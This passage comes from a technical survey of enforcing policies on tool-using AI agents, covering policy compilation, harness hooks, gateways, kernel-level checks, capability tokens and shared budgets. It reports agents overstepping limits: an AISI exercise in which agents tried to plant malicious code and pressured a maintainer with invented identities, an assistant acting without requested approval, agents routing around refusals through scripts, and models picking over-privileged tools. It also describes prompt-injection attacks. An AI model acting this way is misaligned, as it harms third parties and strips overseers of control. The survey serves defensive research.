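Written policies are sometimes ambiguous. The airline policy requires an explicit "yes" from the user before any change to the database, but it doesn't make clear whether one "yes" can cover a list of three changes. The checker required a separate confirmation for each change. If one "yes" covers the list, the violation rate without compiled rules falls from 66.3% to 36.8% for the airline and from 30.8% to 13.6% for retail, so nearly half the airline's original violations depended on how this requirement is read.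 The compiled rules still help under the looser reading, with rates of 2.6% for the airline and 5.3% for retail.

Formal proof doesn't settle such questions. In the system that Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe, a language model writes a policy as a Python function, together with a contract that the function must satisfy. The system first looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them, or has a model choose the likeliest answers if no user is available. It then tests the function on generated cases. Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of this form, known as a Hoare triple:

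{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold when the function p starts, the conditions C_post will hold when it finishes. For the office's payments, C_post might be "if the function allows the payment, the amount is at most $200". When the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

The proof is stronger than anything NOMOS offers, but it shows only that the code satisfies the contract, and a model wrote both. If the model misreads the limit in both places, as in the earlier example of the $500 refund, the proof still succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to confirm that the contract matches their intent. A language model also fills in the function's arguments while the agent runs, so a correct function can still receive the wrong recipient or amount.

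On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard reduced attack success from 51.9% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Asking a language model whether each action broke the policy also reduced it to zero, but the agent then solved only 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard. When the team added VeriGuard's components one by one, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification, so the benchmark provides little evidence of what verification adds.

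Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, try to settle the meaning before anyone writes the policy. Their system breaks the requirements into small statements, which a person or another model approves one by one. From these it computes a floor, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, the most that it may allow. If A(P) is again the set of requests that policy P allows, then for each kind of request the finished policy must satisfy:

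floor ⊆ A(P) ⊆ ceiling

A model writes the policy, and Cedar's solver checks it against both bounds. If the check fails, the model revises the policy and leaves the bounds unchanged. If the document doesn't make clear whether its list of permitted cases is complete, the system refers the question to the reviewer.

AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the known correct one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The gap was wider when the system started from requirements documents and defined its own vocabulary. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of 316 test requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the vocabulary could express 253 requests, and the policies decided 109 of those correctly.

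An example in the paper shows why the reviewer remains essential. A musician lets "band members" download an album. If the vocabulary records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it, not just the musician's. Vatsa and colleagues conclude that no later check can detect the error, because every check uses the same vocabulary.

### When the policy itself is the problem

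A faithful translation can still stop an agent from doing its job. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for medical-record agents into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and empty rules, and a second model judged whether it matched the text. The team then replayed recorded runs through the rules. On tasks with no attacker, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

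Mondl and colleagues present their block rates as evidence that the rules cover much of the policy, but they did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate which patient it meant and to get confirmation before changing anything. Nobody had designed the tasks with these rules in mind, because the benchmark had no policy until another research group wrote one with a language model's help. The test also used recordings, and a live agent might have complied after a refusal. Even so, a hospital seeing these figures would want to reconsider the policy before enforcing it.

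Yu and colleagues had the same problem with AgentDojo, which has no written policy either. They wrote a one-page policy for its bank. The first version required a separate confirmation, which made legitimate tasks fail because AgentDojo's users give one instruction and never reply. Yu and colleagues rewrote the confirmation clause after examining runs without attacks. The revised policy compiled into three rules. The most important one allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's transaction history.

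They then compared NOMOS with Progent, whose rules a model writes afresh from each user's request. Both ran on the bank's tasks with Gemma as the agent:

| | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, model-written rules | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Nine of the 16 attacks that got past Progent occurred in one task, where the user writes "pay the bill, like last month". The request doesn't identify an account, so a policy based on it can't restrict who gets paid, and the attacker's account number passes. The standing rule checks the recipient against the transaction history, however the user phrases the request. Last month's payee is in that history and the attacker isn't, so the rule allows the bill payment and blocks the theft.

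In another task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the correct account number appears only in that file. NOMOS blocks payments to both the attacker's account and the real one, so the attack fails but the bill goes unpaid.

NOMOS's developers ran the comparison, wrote the bank's policy, and have not released their software. They could test only Progent's automatic mode, and with 16 user tasks, the difference in task success without attacks could be due to chance. Progent's language can also restrict payments to a list of payees, so the result is mainly about where the rules come from. Still, it seems right that an organization should not have to work out its payment policy again for each request.

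However, the transaction history is an imperfect test of whom to trust. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed an injected instruction to make a payment but sent the money to someone already in the history, so the rules allowed it. AgentDojo doesn't count these as successful attacks because the attacker's account received nothing. Yu and colleagues also point out that an attacker could become a known counterparty by first sending the victim a small payment. AgentDojo's attackers cannot do this, so the zero in the table does not cover this attack.

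Similar policies reduced success on legitimate tasks much more in other settings. In AgentDojo's Slack workspace, NOMOS cut attack success from 70.5% to zero, but success on legitimate tasks when there was no attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. A typical user there asks the agent to summarize an article that a colleague has posted. The policy allows the agent to open only links that the user has named, so it blocks the colleague's link as it would an attacker's. The losses were smaller in the office workspace (87.5% to 65.0%) and for travel (75.0% to 70.0%).

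### Learning rules from examples

An organization without a suitable policy could derive rules from examples of good and bad behaviour. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a language model propose rules from tool descriptions, recordings of legitimate tasks and attacks that got through. Before deployment, an SMT solver searches for a counterexample to each of a list of safety requirements:

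∃ r, v: Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Safe(r, v)

Here r describes a tool call and its circumstances, and v is the decision to allow or deny it. A solution is a case where the policy's decision breaks a requirement, so the model has to revise the rules. When no solution remains, an administrator reviews the rules, which then become fixed.

The search is possible because each description has a limited number of labels, each with a limited number of values. Ordinary code fills in some of them, such as whether a tool sends data outside the organization. A language model fills in those that require reading, such as whether a payment's recipient came from the user or from an untrusted e-mail. Fixed rules then determine the decision from these labels. An injected instruction therefore can't change the rules, but it might still cause the model to assign the wrong labels, and the solver's result depends on the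 labels being correct.

With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, ActGov cut attack success on AgentDyn from 8.6% to 0.7%, but success on tasks without an attack also fell, from 76.7% to 60.0%. With Progent, 1.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent solved only 21.7% of the tasks. ActGov had a considerable advantage because its rules had been refined on half of the benchmark's attack cases, and Progent had no such preparation.

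The rules also depended heavily on the examples used to develop them. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 10% of its ordinary tasks.

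## Where the check is made

A correct rule has no effect on an action that never reaches the software enforcing it. The office's payment rule could be a sentence in the model's prompt, a function in the harness, a setting on a shared gateway or a check at the bank. Each place has different information and different gaps:

| Place | Information available | What it misses | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
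| Text in the model's context | Everything the model reads | It cannot stop a call | A longer prompt |
| Hook in the harness | The conversation and each call's arguments | What a tool does once it starts | Microseconds for fixed rules, far more for a second model |
| Gateway in front of tools | Calls from every agent that connects through it | Calls by another route, usually the conversation | As for a hook, plus a network trip |
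| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections | The user's intention, changes inside a remote service | A few percent of running time in one system |
| Service that performs the action | The request, the credential and its own records | What led the agent to make the request | Little, if it already checks requests |
| Person | The request as displayed, and what they wanted | Effects that the display leaves out | Seconds or longer |

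### Rules in the prompt

In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose putting an application's "codified policies" between special tags in the prompt. Their example policy for an e-mail assistant forbids the application to modify or send e-mails. An organization can keep such text under version control and test it, so it differs from policy-as-code only in enforcement.

A policy in the prompt only makes a prohibited call less likely. If the model calls the assistant's `send_email` tool, the harness still runs the call. An injected instruction is text in the same context and makes the call more likely, and no fixed rule determines which of the two prevails. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that some models may misread the policies or follow them only in part. They report no test results, but in Yu and colleagues' τ²-bench runs, the airline agent often broke a policy in its prompt.

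A2AS also has "behaviour certificates", which do bind the agent. They list permitted tools and files, and application code checks each request against the list. If a certificate omits `send_email`, any call to that tool fails, whatever the model outputs.

Some instructions can only go in the prompt. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,361 instructions that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. About 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as explaining a change before making it. Software could in principle check the rest, but nearly three quarters of those lacked information the software would need. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't include the command that runs the tests.

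### Hooks and gateways

A hook is a function that the harness calls before it runs a tool. Progent, AgentSpec and NOMOS all check calls at this point. A hook can use the conversation as well as the call's arguments, so it can compare a payment's recipient with the name the user typed. Asking a second language model takes much longer than evaluating fixed rules. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) put a full check by their company's guardrail model at about 190 milliseconds per request.

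Because a hook covers only one harness, a company with ten agents may have ten sets of hooks to maintain. A gateway is a separate server that receives tool calls from all of the agents. AWS, for example, attaches Cedar policies to its gateway. A gateway can also hold the credentials for the tools, so an agent that bypasses it can't log in to them.

Developers often have to add these checks themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company VotalAI sells a gateway of this kind, set out eight requirements for systems in which agents delegate to other agents:

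1. Every agent's authority traces back to a grant by a person.
2. Delegation can only narrow authority.
3. A stolen credential is useless to anyone else.
4. Credentials expire quickly.
5. Keys and secrets change automatically.
6. Revocation reaches the enforcement points promptly.
7. A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to a chain of delegation.
8. Software outside the model makes the decisions.

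Three widely used frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight by default, although none is presented as an authorization system. MCP's authorization specification of July 2026 fully met only the fourth. It partly met several others but did not cover narrowing authority from one agent to the next. The paper's tables are inconsistent about how far MCP covers key changes, revocation and logging. Only the LangGraph result comes from running the software, with a scripted agent in place of a model. The CrewAI and AutoGen results come from inspecting the code, and the MCP result comes from reading the specification.

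They also built a small gateway that meets the requirements. It took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, excluding network time. In simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could reach 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held the main agent's credential. The set-up largely guarantees this result, because the gateway permits exactly the delegated actions. They have not yet tested the gateway with a live model.

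### From a tool call to its effects

A check on tool calls works well for `send_money`, whose arguments describe the whole action, but much less well for a command line. For example, a rule might block `git commit`, the command that records changes to a project, until the tests have passed. The agent writes a script, `release.py`, that contains `git commit`, and uses the command-line tool to run `python3 release.py`. The hook finds no mention of Git in the call and allows it. The script then starts Git as a new process without another tool call, so the hook doesn't run again. Inspecting the script first would help only partly, because a script can download more code or assemble its commands as it runs.

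The operating system is harder to avoid because a process must send it a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

ActPlane enforces rules inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, using eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small programs there. The kernel labels the agent's process, and every process the agent starts, directly or indirectly, inherits the label. One rule kills `git commit` in a labelled process unless the tests have passed since the last edit to the source code. Other rules block an operation before it happens or only send the agent a notice. Each rule includes a plain-language reason, which the agent receives when it breaks the rule.

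The agent can write some of the rules itself, since it usually knows which command runs the tests. It can add restrictions for itself and its sub-agents, but it cannot remove or weaken any rule loaded before it started. Even if a hijacked agent wrote useless rules, the earlier ones would still apply.

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, a model generated two runs that obeyed it and three that broke it, whether directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. A run counts as corrected if the agent complied after the system stepped in.

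| Check | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| A second model reviews each call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on each call | 38 | 28 |
| Data-flow labels on tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without reasons | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The three tool-level checks performed about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones. Giving the agent a reason for each refusal mattered as much as checking in the kernel. With only a generic refusal, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations, but the agent went on to comply in 31.4% of the detected cases, compared with 97.7% when it received a reason. ActPlane also disrupted almost a quarter of the compliant runs, mostly because the model that translated the rules had made them too broad.

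A second test used 361 tasks that ask an agent to do something harmful. Without ActPlane, 106 of them ended badly, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. A model wrote the rules from each task's description, which usually named the file or command to protect because it asked for the harmful act outright. Rules written from an ordinary request would probably catch less. The 28 failures involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes that a database or file service made inside its own container.

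With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane made a replayed agent session take 1.9% longer and a Linux kernel build 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. A rule that names Git can miss another program that does the same job, but other rules can still apply to that program's file writes and connections.

Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each command on a trial basis first. File changes go into a temporary layer, a proxy holds outgoing network requests, and a tracer records the system calls. Tether uses this record to work out which of 11 basic actions, such as reading, copying and uploading, the command performed. If the policy permits all of those actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent. If not, it discards them. The proxy releases or drops each network request in the same way. Tether also tracks which files contain sensitive data, so it allows the agent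 to upload a report but denies the same command once the agent has copied a confidential inventory into that report.

The team replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding and system-administration tasks:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews actions | 91.6% | 9.7% |
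| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Some of Tether's false alarms came from commands that search a whole disk. These searches open secret files along with everything else, so Tether has to treat the agent as having read them.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excludes background processes and database queries. It also excludes attacks that depend on content, such as malicious code in a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other needed a judgement about content. They had also refined their policy on runs from the benchmarks, so new tasks would probably produce more errors. They say the tracer slowed their experiments significantly and suggest using a faster one.

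### Confining the tools

Tools are programs, so a malicious one can do harm without the model's involvement. MCP servers on a user's own computer typically run with all of the user's permissions, so a weather tool could read the user's private keys. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's permission system to MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest that lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves specific folders and addresses, and the server runs in a container that blocks access to anything else. When one malicious maps server replaced Google's address with an attacker's while running, the container blocked the connection.

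A model can draft the manifests from a server's source code. For 48 popular servers, its drafts matched hand-written manifests on 96.5% of individual capabilities. The team also sent drafts to the maintainers of 96 servers. Most never replied, but 17 accepted the draft and four rejected it.

AgentBound stopped nine attacks from two public collections of malicious servers. It did not stop a time-zone tool whose description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address, because the agent's wallet tool had permission to make transfers. Running a server in a container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to its startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to later operations.

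### The service that performs the action

A script that avoids every hook and gateway still has to send the bank a payment order. The bank can check the account's balance and apply one daily limit to all the office's agents, but it receives only that order and a valid credential. It has no record of the e-mail that led to the payment.

Many services that agents use don't even ask for a credential. The figures on MCP servers in the first section come from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each one MCP's opening message. Of these, 7,973 responded as working servers:

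| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first figure overstates the immediate danger. The team examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. MCP's original November 2024 specification did not require authentication for remote servers, which may help explain why practice is uneven.

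Every tested OAuth server had a flaw, but only 119 of the 2,428 were tested. The team started with the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register itself without anyone vetting it. It then removed duplicates and servers it could not test, including 316 with strict enterprise access controls, so the remaining 119 may be weaker than average. The team found 325 flaws in total, and 96.6% of the tested servers had one in the registration process. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. In 81 cases the server could also access another service on the user's behalf, which makes it a potential confused deputy.

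According to Wei and Xiong, the US standards agency NIST has started work on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and the National Security Agency has identified authentication and authorization as MCP's open gaps in a report. They also cite guidance in which OpenAI asks businesses to make each agent identifiable and limit its authority to its task.

### Asking a person

Only the user knows whether an $80 payment is the refund they had in mind. Asking them to approve it uses that knowledge, but only if the request shows who owns the account and the user reads it.

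*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that failures of user review contributed to the incident in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effects. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for instance, authorizes whatever the script contains. Incident reports can't show how often users answer these requests well, because people don't report harm they prevented.

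*Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, argues that a long record of approvals is poor evidence of trust because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A harness that learned from such a record to stop asking could therefore be relying on approvals that didn't reflect trust.

Commercial agents sometimes skip approval requests that their settings suggest they will make. Michael and Roesner tried five agents in May and June 2026. With a tool set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an e-mail draft without requesting approval, and its later explanation was that it had inferred permission from the prompt. ChatGPT needed permission to open Gmail in an ordinary chat, but its agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser for which users could not set permissions.

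A refusal can also block less than the user expects. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another method, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. The harness had applied each refusal to one call. To block the outcome, it would have to turn the refusal into a rule about effects and enforce that rule wherever those effects can occur, including in processes that never make a tool call.

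## Capability caps and where they fall short

A capability cap sets an agent's limits before it starts work. The office might let its assistant pay known payees up to $200 at a time until six o'clock, whatever the assistant reads or decides in the meantime. Written formally, such a cap is a signed grant:

g = (t, C, o, L, B)

Here t is the tool, C a condition on its arguments, o the type of operation (such as reading, writing or paying), L the lifetime of the grant, and B a list of budgets for money, calls and running time. The enforcement point allows a call only if it uses tool t for operation o, satisfies C, arrives within L and keeps every budget b within its limit:

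used(b) + cost(b) ≤ B(b)

The signature lets a distant enforcement point, such as the bank, confirm that the office issued the grant and that nobody has changed it.

The operation type needs its own entry because one tool can often do several things, as when a general web tool can either download a page or submit a form. Wei and Xiong would go further and grant permission for effects instead of tools, such as spending up to $50 or disclosing a summary to Alice, because a tool can change what it does without changing its name. Their enforcement point needs a certified list of everything a call might cause. They concede that they cannot guarantee these lists are complete, and that a wrong list would defeat the check without anyone noticing.

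*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorize each call. In the notation above, they check only t. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes also limiting how much of a tool's output reaches the model and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

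### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

When the assistant delegates a payment to the bookkeeping agent, it should pass on less authority than it has. It could ask the bank for a smaller grant, but the bank would then have to take part in every delegation. Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues at Google published in 2014, let the assistant narrow the grant by itself.

The bank starts with a secret key k and an identifier for the grant. It signs the identifier with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. Each holder who adds a restriction rᵢ uses the previous signature as the key for the next:

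s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, all the restrictions and only the latest signature. That signature is enough to add a restriction, but removing the last restriction would require the previous signature, which nobody can work out from the latest one. When the bank receives the token with a payment order, it recomputes the chain from k, compares the result with the token's signature and checks that every restriction holds.

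| Holder | Restrictions added | What the token now permits |
|---|---|---|
| Office | None | Any payment from the office account |
| Office assistant | Known payees, at most $200, before 18:00 | Payments of up to $200 to known payees today |
| Bookkeeping agent | Only `acct-4471`, at most $80, within ten minutes | Payments of up to $80 to one account |

If an injected e-mail contains an instruction to pay `acct-9902`, the bookkeeping agent can append a restriction that names this account, but the older restriction stays in the token, and no payment can satisfy both. This protection fails if the bookkeeping agent can obtain the assistant's own token, which is wider.

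Anyone who verifies a Macaroon needs the secret key k, which also lets them issue new tokens. Biscuit, a newer open-source format, avoids this with public-key signatures, so any service can check a token using the issuer's public key. Each Biscuit carries a temporary private key. To add a restriction, the holder generates a new key pair, signs the restriction and the new public key with the temporary private key, and then replaces that private key with the new one. Whoever receives the narrowed token doesn't have the earlier private key, so they cannot remove the restriction. Holders write restrictions in a form of Datalog, the query language that Rego is also based on.

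Checking such chains takes little time. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report on cA2A, which adds narrowing credentials to a protocol for passing tasks between agents. Verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per delegation.

A token cannot show whether its first grant was sensible. CAPMAS, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, chooses a scope by matching its meaning to the task and then issues Macaroons. If the match is too broad, so is the grant from which all the narrowed copies are made. A token also doesn't track how often it is used, so unless the bank records each use, the bookkeeping agent could present its $80 token twenty times in ten minutes and pay out $1,600.

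### Agents with more tools than they need

OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, gives every session the same 15 or more tools. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) notes that summarizing a document requires only one of them. The others include tools for running commands and starting sub-agents.

AgentWarden (first circulated as Aethelgard) assigns each session to one of six task types based on the user's first message. It then removes the tools that type doesn't need from both the agent's instructions and the runtime's list of permitted tools. A summarizing session, for example, keeps four tools. To choose which tools to keep, AgentWarden is trained by reinforcement learning on logs of earlier sessions, with rewards for completed tasks and penalties for unused tools and blocked calls. Over 100 test tasks, the average number of available tools fell from 13.0 to 5.8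 with hand-written rules and to 4.5 with learned rules. The agent called about one tool per task in every condition.

This large reduction in tools hardly affected prompt injection, whose success rate on AgentDojo fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in tool outputs, whereas AgentWarden governs tool calls. That can't fully explain the result, because most of the attackers' goals, such as moving money, also require a tool call. A more likely reason is that the attacks used tools the cap had left in place. For example, a banking assistant needs `send_money` to pay bills, and an attacker can use the same tool to steal money. AgentWarden's strictest rules, which cover commands and sub-agents, blocked all 70 attempts to run a command in a separate trial of 500 tasks.

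Even a narrow cap usually leaves an agent several ways to do a task, and many models choose one with more authority than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools that can complete the task, three of which have excessive privileges. To change one employee's manager, for example, an agent can use the ordinary personnel form or bypass the usual checks by writing directly to the staff database. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, so the test also shows how agents respond when a tool fails.

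Six of the eleven models used an excessive tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose an excessive tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of excessive tools. It made one small model far less willing to carry out harmful tasks but raised its use of excessive tools from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at excessive tool use worked better, but Qwen3-8B still used excessive tools in 27.0% of scenarios.

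Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels reduced premature use of excessive tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. But most models then tried each ordinary tool only once before turning to an excessive one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without an excessive tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels alongside enforcement.

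Agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions for a kind of task. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on choosing a skill from a library and then on choosing tools within an assigned skill. The models failed in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases when choosing skills and 45.2% to 66.6% when choosing tools, mostly by choosing more than the request needed. The range for tools probably overstates the danger, because the test counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, even a read-only one. The models also weren't told to limit their privileges. Still, a skill that describes its own limits in prose clearly doesn't work as a cap.

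### Choosing a cap for each task

If an ordinary tool is enough, the simplest course is to withhold the excessive one. Someone or something must then determine what is enough. MiniScope, which Zhu, Tseng and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this from the agent's plan. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects permissions that cover the plan and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope orders permissions by which OAuth scopes contain others, and settles the remaining choices with an integer program, a calculation that finds the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices. In a simple version, each permission i has a cost wᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if the agent receives it and 0 if not:

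minimize Σ wᵢxᵢ, such that the chosen permissions cover every call in the plan

There may be no single least set of permissions for a task. To find an invoice, an assistant could get read access to the whole inbox, or read and write access to a single folder. Neither option contains the other, so "least privilege" doesn't determine which to grant, and the choice depends on the drawbacks of each. Benchmarks tend to leave such cases out. For example, ToolPrivBench's reviewers discarded scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege.

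Cloudflare, a company that runs network and security services, starts from the task instead of the plan. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, describes a design in which someone approves a template for each recurring task, such as "reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel". When a run starts, the system computes a ceiling that the agent cannot raise:

ceiling = template ∩ user's authority ∩ agent service's authority

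The resource owner's rules then also apply. An agent that needs more access has to start again as a newly authorized task. This restriction suits a nightly job better than an office assistant, whose users may ask for anything.

A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can also lower the ceiling during a run. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two company ledgers and posts a summary to a messaging channel. Once the agent requests the ledgers, the system closes its connections to the processor and to vendor support, but leaves the finance channel open. The system withholds the ledger data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new limits. If one doesn't respond, the agent never receives the data.

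Templates change only between runs. The system proposes removing permissions that have gone unused over many successful runs, or adding one whose absence seems to have caused failures, and a person decides whether to make the change. Silverlock warns against automating this decision, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency. The Agent Access Model is a reference design without test results. Silverlock expects broad ratchet rules to block some legitimate work until administrators refine them.

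### Access wider than anyone intended

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, ran several models through a hacking exercise on a simulated network and gave them open internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

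AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and this one permission also gave them the authority to open accounts, publish code and deceive strangers. No agent broke out of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls the incident an authority failure and contrasts it with other 2026 incidents in which models defeated the controls meant to isolate them.

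The figures don't measure how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But some agents acted this way even with correct instructions.

A cap on the type of operation, allowing downloads but blocking submissions, would probably have stopped the most serious actions. The agents needed to download software, whereas creating accounts and proposing code changes both send data out. Blocking whole websites would have been too crude, because GitHub hosts useful tools as well as the project that the agent attacked. A filter that cannot decrypt traffic cannot distinguish a download from a submission. Silverlock notes that the network can enforce this distinction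 only if the protocol reveals it or the traffic passes through a trusted point that can read it. AISI is now adding to these exercises the fine-grained network controls it already used in its other evaluations.

Some proposals would cap the model itself rather than its permissions. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose legal limits on agency. They distinguish agency from intelligence and define it by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. They would measure these properties from the model's internal activity but have not yet tested the method. They compare their limits to proposed treaties that would cap the computing power used to train advanced models. Limits on the model would complement caps on permissions but couldn't replace them, since even a weak model can empty an account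 if it has an unrestricted payment tool.

### Budgets that add up

Suppose a cap allows an agent to make 20 payments an hour of up to $100 each, for a total of $2,000 an hour. If the office gives five agents their own copies of the cap, together they can spend $10,000 an hour, though no rule states that total. If the count resets on the hour, an agent could also exceed the hourly limit by making 20 payments at 10:59 and 20 more at 11:00.

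The five agents need to draw on one shared budget, and the budget has to cope with simultaneous requests. In the earlier example, two parallel payments of $200 took a running total of $300 past its $500 limit. Wei and Xiong solve this with atomic reservation, in which a ledger checks the budget and sets the money aside in one step that no other request can interrupt:

1. The enforcement point asks the ledger to reserve the amount. The ledger agrees only if money already spent, money already reserved and the new amount together stay within the budget.
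2. The enforcement point sends the payment with an identifier that stays the same if it has to retry, so that the bank can recognize a duplicate.
3. If the payment succeeds, the ledger records the reservation as spent. If it fails, the ledger releases the money. If no answer comes, the ledger counts the money as spent until the bank can say what happened.

In the example, the first $200 request reserves the rest of the $500, and the ledger refuses the second. The general proof is short. Let B be the budget. At the start, and after every step, the ledger keeps

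reserved + spent ≤ B

so total spending can never exceed B, however many agents share it. The proof assumes that every payment goes through the ledger, that the enforcement point refuses payments when it cannot reach the ledger, and that the bank either recognizes duplicates or can report what happened to a payment.

The guarantee covers only one task's budget. Someone who splits a goal into n tasks, each with a new budget of B, can spend nB. Wei and Xiong therefore add a rolling budget for each user across all tasks. Every agent's payments then depend on the same central records, so an outage there stops all payments.

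### Permitted actions with forbidden results

Some actions are harmful only in combination. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends e-mail. Neither is malicious, but together they can leak a confidential file. A budget on each tool doesn't prevent the leak, because one read and one message are enough.

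Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a gateway that records which types of action a session has already included. An administrator assigns each tool to a type and lists pairs of types that may not occur in the same session, such as reading confidential records and sending external mail. A scope then has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted action types A, permitted classes of data D and prohibited pairs X. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines their scopes:

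(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions can therefore only shrink along a chain of agents, and prohibitions can only accumulate.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if X contains at least one pair of action types that the outcome requires. To produce the outcome, the agent would have to perform both actions in that pair. By the time it requested the later one, the earlier one would be in the session's record, so the gateway would refuse. This argument needs three assumptions:

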